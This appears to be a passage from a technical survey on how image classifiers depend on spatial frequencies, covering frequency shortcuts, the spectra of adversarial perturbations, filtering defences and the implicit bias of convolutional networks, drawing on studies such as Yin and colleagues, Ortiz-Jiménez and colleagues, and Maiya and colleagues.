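A network may depend on fine detail even when it could classify images without it. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people can still recognise the objects. One keeps only the frequencies within a radius of 11, about 37% of the total. The other removes a random tenth of all frequencies, the same ones in every picture. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the error rates.

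| Trained on | Unfiltered test pictures | Low-pass test pictures | Randomly masked test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly masked | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on images without high frequencies had an error rate on ordinary images only about one percentage point higher than the standard network's. The standard network made more than four times as many errors when those frequencies were removed from the images. A 92-layer network gave similar results, so depth made little difference.

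Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics of their training pictures rather than abstract concepts. Their results show that the networks depend on the frequency spectrum of their training data, but some of the added errors may occur because filtered pictures are unfamiliar, rather than because filtering removes useful information. Deleting a random tenth of the frequencies doubled the standard network's errors, even though it removes little that is specific to fine detail. Training on all three versions of the pictures nearly closed the gap, although Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything more abstract.

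Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found an even sharper contrast in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They used the cosine transform to remove all but the lowest quarter of CIFAR-10's frequencies. A standard network classified only 27.5% of the filtered test pictures correctly, while a network trained on filtered pictures reached 89.7% on the original test set, about three points below normal.

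Object detectors also rely on fine detail. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested one on 5,000 photographs. Its average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when it was given only the low-frequency parts of the images, and to 10.7% when it was given only the high-frequency parts. In 1,684 of the photographs, however, the detector recognised some objects better with the high frequencies removed, and the team could not see why.

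### The Fourier heat map

To measure sensitivity, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a picture of a single wave with frequency $(i,j)$ and l2 norm 1. Each test picture $x$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the size of the wave and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random, drawn separately for each colour channel. The error rate over many pictures gives one point of the map, and repeating this for every frequency gives the whole map, with frequency zero at the centre.

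On CIFAR-10, with $v=4$, a network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Results on ImageNet were similar at $v=15.7$, where some waves cut accuracy to below 30%. These waves are far larger than common attack budgets allow (l2 norms of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 6.1 on ImageNet). They are also much cruder than adversarial perturbations because they are not fitted to the image or the network.

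A heat map can't show whether a frequency band helps a network classify, because an added wave might either imitate a feature of another class or mask what the network was using.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a measure closer to an attack, searching for the smallest perturbation within one frequency band that changes the network's prediction for each image. They called the l2 norm of this perturbation the margin in that band. On CIFAR-10, margins were fairly even across the spectrum. On ImageNet and handwritten digits, they were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, so coarse patterns fooled those networks most easily.

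This seems to contradict the ImageNet heat map because the two measure different things. The heat map records the effect of an arbitrary wave, whereas the margin depends on the most damaging mixture of waves in a band. A network can withstand a typical broad wave and still fail against a well-chosen combination. The heat map also covered only the innermost 63 by 63 frequencies out of 224 by 224, so even its outer edge is fairly low in the full spectrum.

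The pattern of margins could come from the architecture rather than the data. To test this, the team swapped the low and high frequencies of every training picture and trained new networks. On ImageNet and the digits, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though not as an exact mirror image. Training on low-pass CIFAR-10 pictures also made the margins at high frequencies very large. Because both experiments changed the data and kept the architecture fixed, they are good evidence that a network becomes sensitive in the frequency bands where it found useful features.

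The tests give different results on real data. ImageNet images contain enough high-frequency information to classify them with more than 50% accuracy, but changing a standard network's answer takes a comparatively large perturbation at those frequencies.

### Frequency shortcuts

A whole frequency band is a coarse unit of analysis, because a network might use a few frequencies to recognise one class and different ones for another. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, which they define as small sets of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a particular class.

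1. Take the test pictures of one class, remove a single frequency and record how much the loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency, and keep the 5% whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Filter all test pictures, whatever their class, so that only these frequencies remain.
4. Count how many pictures of the class the network still recognises, and how many others it now assigns to that class.

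A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes recognised 80% of zebras when the pictures contained only 5% of their frequencies. When other pictures contained only those same frequencies, it labelled 12% of them as zebras. For container ships, the figures were 54% and 19%. The network also assigned high confidence to "zebra" for a person in zebra-patterned clothes. On a set of paintings, toys and sketches that used horses in place of zebras, it recognised 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% across classes.

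That method tests frequencies one at a time and can miss sets that matter only together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, instead tried thousands of random combinations and refined the best ones in stages. Using only the frequencies this search selected, the network recognised 88% of airliner pictures, compared with 8% using those the old method selected. On the full ImageNet, the strongest case was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of these pictures when intact and 94% when only about 5% of their frequencies were kept, so the removed frequencies had been making the pictures harder to recognise.

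These shortcuts can involve low or high frequencies, and can correspond to textures, shapes or colours. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures whose class depends on fine patterns, such as tissue scans, fabrics and types of ground. Networks still based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. When the team removed those frequencies from both training and test pictures, accuracy rose by up to 10%. For a ResNet-50 on tissue scans, it rose from 84% to 88%. Removing information normally can't improve accuracy, so the network must have been using the low frequencies in place of better evidence. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%.

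Other shortcuts are close to invisible. Cameras and image editors leave slight traces in the pixels, and Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated whether networks learn them. Camera settings can vary with the subject of a photograph. In a large web collection, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, JPEG settings are only weakly associated with the class, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

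The team then deliberately strengthened this association. They gave each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and applied it to a chosen share of the class's training pictures, with random settings for the rest. As the share grew, a ResNet-50 encoded the JPEG setting more strongly and was more confused by matching compression between pictures of different classes. Strong associations lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pictures but raised it on pictures compressed by the same rule. The network also became better at encoding traces the team had not manipulated, such as the make of the camera. When trained with no association, it could hardly identify the JPEG settings and did worse at this than a network trained on the original ImageNet. Networks therefore seem to pick up even the weak natural association.

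Blurring some of the training pictures made networks less sensitive to compression and other processing, with only a slight loss of accuracy, but did little to reduce their sensitivity to camera traces. The processing traces are therefore probably mostly in fine detail, but it is less clear where the camera traces are.

### Why high-frequency features tend to be fragile

Yin and colleagues thought it likely that the faint high-frequency features their models used are related to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Simple geometry gives a reason to expect this. Take a linear feature $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2=1$, and a classifier that compares it with a threshold $b$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the feature by $w\cdot\delta$, which can't exceed $\|\delta\|_2$ and equals it when $\delta$ points along $w$. The smallest l2 attack that reaches the threshold therefore has the norm

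$$|\,w\cdot x-b\,| .$$

Frequency doesn't appear in this formula. If the Fourier transform is scaled to preserve lengths, changing a wave's amplitude by one unit takes a perturbation of the same size at every frequency. But the data lie closer to the threshold at high frequencies, because fine waves in photographs have much less amplitude than broad ones. Suppose a fine wave typically has a sixteenth of the amplitude of a broad one, and two classes differ in each wave by the same proportion of its typical amplitude, so that both waves predict the label equally well. If moving the low-frequency feature to its threshold takes a perturbation of size 1.6, moving the high-frequency feature to its threshold takes only 0.1. An attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.5 can reverse the high-frequency feature but not the low-frequency one. Goh's formula for linear features implies the same.

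This is only a tendency, because a feature can combine many waves. If the classes differ in 256 high-frequency waves at once, each at a distance of 0.1, the combined feature lies $0.1\times\sqrt{256}=1.6$ from its threshold, the same distance as the single broad wave.

One can also easily construct data in which the tendency reverses. For example, two datasets could contain grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1. In the first, the classes differ in a fine checkerboard that raises or lowers each pixel by 0.1, with the light and dark squares swapped between classes. In the second, the classes differ only in overall brightness, which is 0.01 above average in one class and 0.01 below it in the other. If nothing else varies in these directions, each feature perfectly predicts the labels in its dataset.

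| Feature | Frequency | Distance to threshold | After an l2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 0.1 per pixel | Highest | 3.2 | 2.7, still correct |
| Overall brightness, 0.01 per pixel | Zero | 0.32 | −0.18, reversed |

Of the two features, only the high-frequency one is robust. An l-infinity attack of 8/255, about 0.03, gives the same result, since it can cancel the low-frequency difference of 0.01 but not the high-frequency difference of 0.1. A brightness shift of 0.01 could not reveal the class in ordinary photographs, where brightness varies far more than that, but it might in scans made under fixed lighting.

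There is some evidence from real networks that shortcuts can be robust. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio attacked ImageNet models with a single gradient step at 4/255, and accuracy held up better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes, especially where the shortcut was strong. They suggest that such a small perturbation hardly alters a texture. However, a one-step attack is weak, and the models were generally more accurate on these classes before the attack.

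The small margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found at low frequencies on ImageNet add another condition, which is that a fragile pattern in the data creates a weakness only if the network uses it. If a network barely responds to the finest detail, an attacker gains little by changing that detail, however easy the change is to make. Equating "high-frequency" with "non-robust" therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than it fits larger photographs.

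If fine detail were the main weakness, making a network less responsive to it should help. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried this without retraining by smoothing the first layer's filters, adding to each weight the weights of its eight neighbours. Accuracy under PGD at about 8/255 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network had 40.3% accuracy under the same attack. The smoothing was crude and damaged the network in other ways, but the gain in robustness was small for such a large loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

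The benefit of restricting frequencies during training depends on the dataset. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks to use particular frequency ranges and found that, under the same constraint, accuracy under attack differed by up to 41 percentage points between datasets.

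## Are adversarial perturbations mostly high-frequency?

Whether a perturbation counts as high-frequency depends on what it is compared with. In a 32 by 32 image, the central 16 by 16 block of the spectrum covers the lower half of the frequencies in each direction but holds only 256 of the 1,024 coefficients. Random noise with equal energy at every frequency therefore has 75% of its energy outside that block. An attack with 75% of its energy there is no more concentrated in the high frequencies than this noise.

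Photographs give a very different baseline. If amplitude falls with frequency at the average rate for natural scenes, only about 12% of a picture's energy, excluding its mean brightness, lies outside the block.

### Spectra before and after adversarial training

Yin and colleagues attacked every test picture with PGD, subtracted the original picture from each result, and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the successful perturbations. These were spread evenly across frequencies for a network with standard training, but concentrated at low frequencies for an adversarially trained network, where their spectrum was much like that of a photograph.

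Adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity in the same direction. On the Fourier heat map, it made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to high-frequency waves and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to the 3 by 3 block around frequency zero, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. There was a similar trade-off with ordinary image corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy under impulse noise from 54.3% to 68.8%, but lowered it from 90.0% to 72.6% under simulated fog, which mostly changes low frequencies.

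In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) measured perturbations made for an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and reported that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at low frequencies. This agrees with what Yin and colleagues found for adversarially trained networks. It appears to contradict the usual view, but it doesn't apply to networks with standard training.

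Their filtering test shows that this network used little fine detail. Keeping only the central 16 by 16 block of frequencies lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 76.7% to 74.2% and raised its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 43.1% to 46.1%. Lin and colleagues' standard network had lost most of its accuracy under a slightly tighter filter.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares perturbations for a standard network, an adversarially trained network, and a linear classifier trained on the frozen internal representations of a diffusion model. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations for the diffusion-based classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, perturbations for the standard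 network had less high-frequency content than on CIFAR-10, but still the most mid-frequency content of the three models. The paper rescales each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so only the shapes of the spectra can be compared.

The spectrum also depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that works through the decoder of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are concentrated near frequency zero, while perturbations from the pixel-based attacks in the comparison extend to higher frequencies.

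The choice of norm also affects a perturbation's frequencies, because l-infinity attacks take the sign of the gradient, which spreads energy to other frequencies. Suppose the gradient along a row of eight pixels is a single smooth wave, positive over the first four pixels and negative over the last four. Its sign is +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1. This row of signs has 85% of its energy at one cycle and 15% at three cycles, although the gradient had none at three. An l-infinity perturbation can therefore contain high frequencies to which the network did not respond.

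### Why compression and blur fail as defences

If perturbations were confined to high frequencies, a defender could remove them by filtering out those frequencies. JPEG compression does roughly this, since it stores fine detail less precisely.

Filtering helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Chen and colleagues ran PGD against convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, then low-pass filtered the adversarial images. As they let more frequencies through, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, but vision transformers already showed a difference. They concluded that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce a convolutional network's vulnerability.

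That conclusion is too strong. If a perturbation at 8/255 has a flat spectrum, a low-pass filter with a radius of 4 reduces its l2 norm from 1.74 to about 0.39. The low-frequency part may have been harmless only because it was small. An attacker who knew about the filter would put the whole perturbation budget into the frequencies that pass through it.

PGD makes this adjustment automatically if the attacker includes the filter in the attack. Let $P$ be a low-pass filter placed in front of the classifier $f$. The attacker now maximises $L(f(P(x+\delta)),y)$, and the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

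$$\nabla_\delta L = P\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=P(x+\delta)} .$$

The filter removes the same frequencies from the gradient as from the picture, so under an l2 budget each step of the attack changes only frequencies that reach the classifier. The defence works only if the classifier is robust at those frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that their standard network was fragile at almost every frequency, and concluded that removing high frequencies should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack.

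JPEG compression is a little harder to attack because it also rounds the coefficients, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can use a smooth approximation of the rounding step or an attack that needs no gradients.

### Attacks confined to low frequencies

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) used the boundary attack, which needs only the model's top answer. The attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, then takes random steps towards the original picture while keeping the answer wrong. The paper used low-frequency noise for these steps instead of ordinary noise. Against models that transformed their input images as a defence, the ordinary version consistently failed to find an imperceptible perturbation, while the low-frequency version usually succeeded. The low-frequency version also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial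 service, where its perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries.

Restricting an attack to any small set of directions makes the search easier, but this alone cannot explain the success of low-frequency attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to four sets of frequencies of equal size: low, middle, high and random. On pictures 299 pixels wide, a typical set contained 128 by 128 cosine frequencies, about 18% of the total. The low-frequency attack always did best of the four.

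The team tested low-frequency attacks on the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained ImageNet network. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the defended networks were about as vulnerable to these attacks as an undefended one. The winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no more protection than the network behind it did alone.

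Low frequencies had no such advantage against undefended networks, and the unrestricted attack did better there. The results also did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose small images contain a much narrower range of frequencies. The low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255, while the team considered unrestricted perturbations of the same size imperceptible. The experiments exposed a weakness in the defences of the time, but they do not show that ordinary networks are most vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

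Vision-language models can also be attacked at low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports high success rates for low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted PGD. However, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed a perturbation size of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255.

### How the dataset changes the answer

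Maiya and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that their frequencies depend on the dataset. They call their band-limited attack DCT-PGD. If $D$ is the cosine transform and $M$ is a mask with a 1 for each allowed frequency and a 0 for the rest, an l-infinity step is

$$\delta_f=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(D^{-1}\big(M\odot D(\nabla_x L)\big)\Big).$$

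The attack transforms the gradient into frequencies, removes the forbidden ones and transforms the result back. Taking the sign then puts some energy back into the forbidden frequencies, as in the row of eight pixels.

The team first measured how strongly a network's top score responds to each frequency of a perturbation. For a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10, the response was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version with 200 classes and 64 by 64 images), the response was already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further.

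They then attacked one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to the standard network, and low-frequency attacks did the most to the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing the pattern. The idea that adversarial training shifts a network from high to low frequencies therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

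A third experiment tested how much networks need each frequency band during training. The team divided the 64 frequencies into four bands of 16, then trained networks while randomly deleting a set share of one band from the training pictures. They tested the networks on intact pictures. The table shows roughly how much accuracy the networks lost when the team deleted 90% of the lowest band.

| Dataset | Picture width | Classes | Loss of accuracy |
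|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 10 | 2% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 pixels | 200 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 224 pixels | 1,000 | 35% |

Deleting nearly all of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. Low frequencies seem to matter far more for ImageNet, which fits the other two experiments.

However, the datasets in the table differ in more than the content of their pictures. Tasks with more classes are harder, so losing the same information may reduce accuracy more. The frequency bands also mean different things in each dataset, because they refer to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The lowest frequency in each block is its average brightness. Together these averages form a thumbnail of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, but one of 28 by 28 pixels on ImageNet, which is enough to recognise many objects. Some of what counts as low-frequency on ImageNet would be fine detail if the same picture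 were shrunk to 32 pixels. Maiya and colleagues repeated the first experiment on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and saw similar behaviour, so picture size is unlikely to explain that result. They do not report the same check for the deletion experiment.

### Adversarial training in selected bands

Maiya and colleagues also restricted the perturbations used in adversarial training to a single frequency band. Networks trained this way resisted attacks in that band, even when it was the lowest one. Training against middle or high frequencies protected networks from attacks across a fairly broad range of frequencies, while training against low frequencies protected them across a narrower range.

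Yin and colleagues had been less successful with random noise. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The network did become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Its robustness to the noise did not carry over to fog because the two had different structure, despite having the same amplitudes.

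To study the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, Maiya and colleagues mixed low-frequency and high-frequency steps during adversarial training:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}}).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising $\lambda$ increased robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at $\lambda=0.9$. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped sharply. The team thinks the results differ because a network needs protection at the frequencies that matter most for its dataset, and on CIFAR-10 these include the high ones. The experiment changes the attack used in training, so it is good evidence that the choice of frequencies affects robustness. It doesn't show that a network becomes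 robust by preferring low frequencies, because every network also trained on adversarial examples.

### Does a preference for low frequencies make a network robust?

Chan, Ong and Tan tested this by changing the preference directly. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, added a term to the training loss that acts on the spectrum of the network's input gradient. For a single row of the spectrum, with amplitudes $M_1,\dots,M_l$ from the lowest frequency to the highest, the low-frequency bias is

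$$B_{\text{low}}=\prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. With three frequencies, this is simply $M_1/M_3$. The full measure adds up such products over all rows and columns, and training minimises $L-\lambda\log B_{\text{low}}$. The team calls the method Jacobian frequency regularisation, or JaFR.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. One-step adversarial training uses a single gradient step to make each training attack, which takes little compute but often fails. GradAlign is an existing remedy for this failure that aligns the gradients at nearby inputs. A dash means that the team reported no figure.

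| Training | Unaltered pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0% | – |
| Standard with JaFR | 93.1% | 0% | – |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 0.01% | 0% |
| One-step adversarial with JaFR | 79.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% |
| One-step adversarial with GradAlign | 80.1% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 49.6% | 46.6% |

JaFR alone shifted the gradient towards lower frequencies but gave no robustness to PGD, possibly because $B_{\text{low}}$ measures only the shape of the spectrum. Doubling every amplitude leaves $B_{\text{low}}$ unchanged, so a network can satisfy the new term while responding just as strongly to perturbations overall. The shift was also moderate, and stronger regularisation made the network worse overall.

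Combined with one-step adversarial training, JaFR raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 46.3%, and the gain held under AutoAttack. Without JaFR, the network was 85.1% accurate under the one-step attack used in training but almost always wrong under PGD. GradAlign fixed this failure just as well without targeting any frequency, so JaFR's gain is weaker evidence than it appears that a preference for low frequencies causes robustness. JaFR may instead help by keeping one-step training from collapsing, with the low-frequency gradient as a by-product. It was also unreliable on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where accuracy under PGD averaged 19.6% with a standard deviation of 16.3 points between runs.

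In a second set of interventions, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) started from networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures while matching activity in regions of the human visual cortex. Matching the later visual regions made the networks more robust. The team measured the share of each network's PGD perturbations that fell in each octave, a band whose top frequency is twice its bottom one.

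In every network, power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the high ones. The team sees this as consistent with a reliance on fine detail, but noise would show the same rise because higher octaves contain more coefficients. In an image 224 pixels wide, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles contains four times as many as the octave from 28 to 56. The differences between networks are more informative, because the number of coefficients is the same for all of them.

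The more robust networks had more perturbation power between 28 and 56 cycles per picture, a range that earlier research had found critical for human object recognition. The rank correlation between power and robustness was 0.98 in this range, 0.87 below 3.5 cycles, and −0.81 between 56 and 112 cycles. Without the study's later results, frequency preference would have seemed an almost complete explanation.

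Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same preferences without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phase of every frequency outside a chosen band, which destroys the structure there but keeps the amplitudes. Judging by the perturbation spectra, this did make the networks more sensitive in the chosen bands. A preference for the 28 to 56 cycle range made them less robust, and a stronger preference reduced robustness further. A preference for low frequencies gave at best a modest gain, even though it changed the spectrum far more than matching brain activity had. A preference for both ranges, like that of the brain-guided networks, also reduced robustness.

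Scrambling may have taught the networks other things besides a preference for certain frequencies. Still, the results make it unlikely that this preference explains most of the benefit of brain data. Shao and colleagues suggest that the preference emerges as networks learn more human-like representations, which improve robustness in some other way.

The diffusion-based classifier supports the same conclusion. Its perturbation spectrum on CIFAR-10 resembled that of a robust network, but it was more robust than a standard network only against small perturbations and still needed adversarial training to be competitive. In a later experiment, Huang, Chen and Lin added a term to adversarial training that pulled a classifier's representations towards those of the diffusion model. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.35% to 64.09%. This small gain came from responding less to low-frequency changes,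 as the classifier's input gradient shrank most at low frequencies, where it had been largest.

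## Why would training favour some frequencies over others?

The frequencies that an attack exploits depend partly on the dataset, but the design of the network may matter too. A large network can usually fit its training pictures with many different sets of weights, which give the same answers on those pictures but different answers elsewhere. The architecture and the optimiser determine which of these solutions training finds. Researchers call this preference for some solutions implicit bias, because the loss itself does not favour any of them.

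### One picture, three networks

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The training set is a single "picture" of two pixels with values 1 and 2, for which the network should output 1. The networks are linear, so their layers together compute one weighted sum of the pixels. Any weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1+2\beta_2=1$ fit perfectly.

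The experiment used three kinds of two-layer network. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every pixel. In a diagonal network, each layer multiplies each pixel by its own weight. In the convolutional network, the filter was as wide as the picture. Starting from small weights, gradient descent brought each network close to a different solution. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the weights and show the most that an attack of size 1 can change the output, for three ways of measuring that size.

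| Network | Weights | l2 budget | l-infinity budget | Budget for each Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Diagonal | 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The convolutional network gives both pixels the same weight, so its output depends only on their overall brightness and not on the difference between them. That difference is the only other frequency in a two-pixel image.

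Each network is the most robust of the three under one budget. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) generalises this to classifiers. Without adversarial training, a two-layer linear convolutional network with full-width filters is as robust as a linear classifier can be if the budget limits each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation separately. That doesn't help under the usual budgets, and in the example the convolutional network is the most vulnerable of the three to an l-infinity attack.

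### Why depth makes the spectrum sparser

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out the bias for networks of any depth. Their network has $L$ layers, of which the first $L-1$ are convolutions with full-width filters and the last is fully connected. Let $\beta$ be the weights of the single linear classifier that the layers amount to, and $\hat\beta$ its Fourier transform. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent heads towards a solution of

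$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge 1\ \text{for all } n,\qquad \|\hat\beta\|_p=\Big(\sum_d|\hat\beta_d|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The condition requires every training image to lie on the correct side of the boundary by some margin. Among the classifiers that meet it, the penalty favours those that use few frequencies. Training a fully connected linear network minimises $\|\beta\|_2$ instead, whatever the network's depth, and so does not favour sparse spectra.

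The exponent $2/L$ comes from the way layers combine. A convolution is a multiplication in the Fourier domain, so each coefficient $\hat\beta_d$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer. Gradient descent on this problem favours a small sum of squared weights. For $L$ factors whose product has size $c$, the sum of squares is smallest when each factor has size $c^{1/L}$, which gives $Lc^{2/L}$. Summing this over all frequencies gives $L\sum_d|\hat\beta_d|^{2/L}$.

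A classifier with one Fourier coefficient of size 1 and a classifier with four of size 0.5 both have an l2 norm of 1, so training a fully connected network favours neither. In a convolutional network with $L$ layers, the penalty $\sum_d|\hat\beta_d|^{2/L}$ is always 1 for the first classifier. For the second it is 2 with two layers, 2.8 with four and 3.5 with ten. Deeper convolutional networks are therefore more strongly biased towards sparse spectra. With more than two layers, though, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be the best solution.

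The sparsity penalty applies equally to all frequencies, so the data determine whether the classifier keeps low or high ones. In photographs, low-frequency waves usually have larger amplitudes than high-frequency waves. When the two predict the label equally well, the classifier can therefore reach the margin with a smaller coefficient on the low-frequency wave. On its own, this theorem suggests that classifiers trained on photographs will favour low frequencies.

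### The argument from small filters

Practical convolutional networks mostly use small filters, often three pixels wide. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues proposed that these filters are one of the main causes of high-frequency adversarial perturbations. A revised version appeared as *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024). The argument has five steps.

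1. A small filter is zero everywhere except on a few neighbouring pixels.
2. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a small region cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies.
3. A small filter therefore cannot respond to low frequencies alone, and some of its energy must lie at high ones.
4. The spectra of successive filters multiply, so the classifier as a whole also responds to high frequencies.
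5. An attack follows the gradient, which in a linear network is simply $\beta$, so the perturbation contains high frequencies too.

Two averaging filters illustrate the third step. One replaces each pixel in a row of 32 with the mean of 3 neighbouring pixels, and the other uses the mean of 15. The table shows how much of each wave's amplitude remains.

| Cycles across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
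|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-pixel average | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 15-pixel average | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The wide filter removes nearly everything above one cycle, while the narrow one lets through a third of the finest wave. About 7% of the narrow filter's energy lies above eight cycles, compared with 2% for the wide one.

However, both are still low-pass filters. The uncertainty principle forces a small filter to spread across frequencies, but those frequencies need not be high. Flipping the sign of every second weight turns a low-pass filter into a high-pass filter of the same width, with the same sum of squared weights. If training keeps squared weights small, it penalises a classifier that uses high frequencies exactly as much as its low-frequency counterpart.

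The penalty for small filters confirms this symmetry. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, derived it for two-layer linear networks on inputs with $D$ pixels. For filters one pixel wide, it is proportional to $\|\beta\|_2$, as in a fully connected network. For full-width filters it is proportional to $\|\hat\beta\|_1$, and for sizes in between it lies between the two. With filters two pixels wide, the penalty is

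$$2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{d=0}^{D-1}\frac{|\hat\beta_d|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi d/D)}}\,.$$

A positive $\alpha$ lowers the penalty on low frequencies, and a negative one lowers it on high frequencies. The formula uses the value that gives the classifier the lowest penalty. Small filters therefore favour classifiers whose frequencies lie close together at either the low or the high end of the spectrum.

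Yun and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with a two-pixel filter, trained on a single picture, and found that the picture determines whether the network favours low or high frequencies. If neighbouring pixels mostly have the same sign, the network learns a low-pass filtered copy of the picture, and if they mostly have opposite signs, it learns a high-pass filtered copy. A single photograph would normally give the low-pass result. With many photographs, the result probably depends on a weighted difference between the classes, in which fine detail could dominate.

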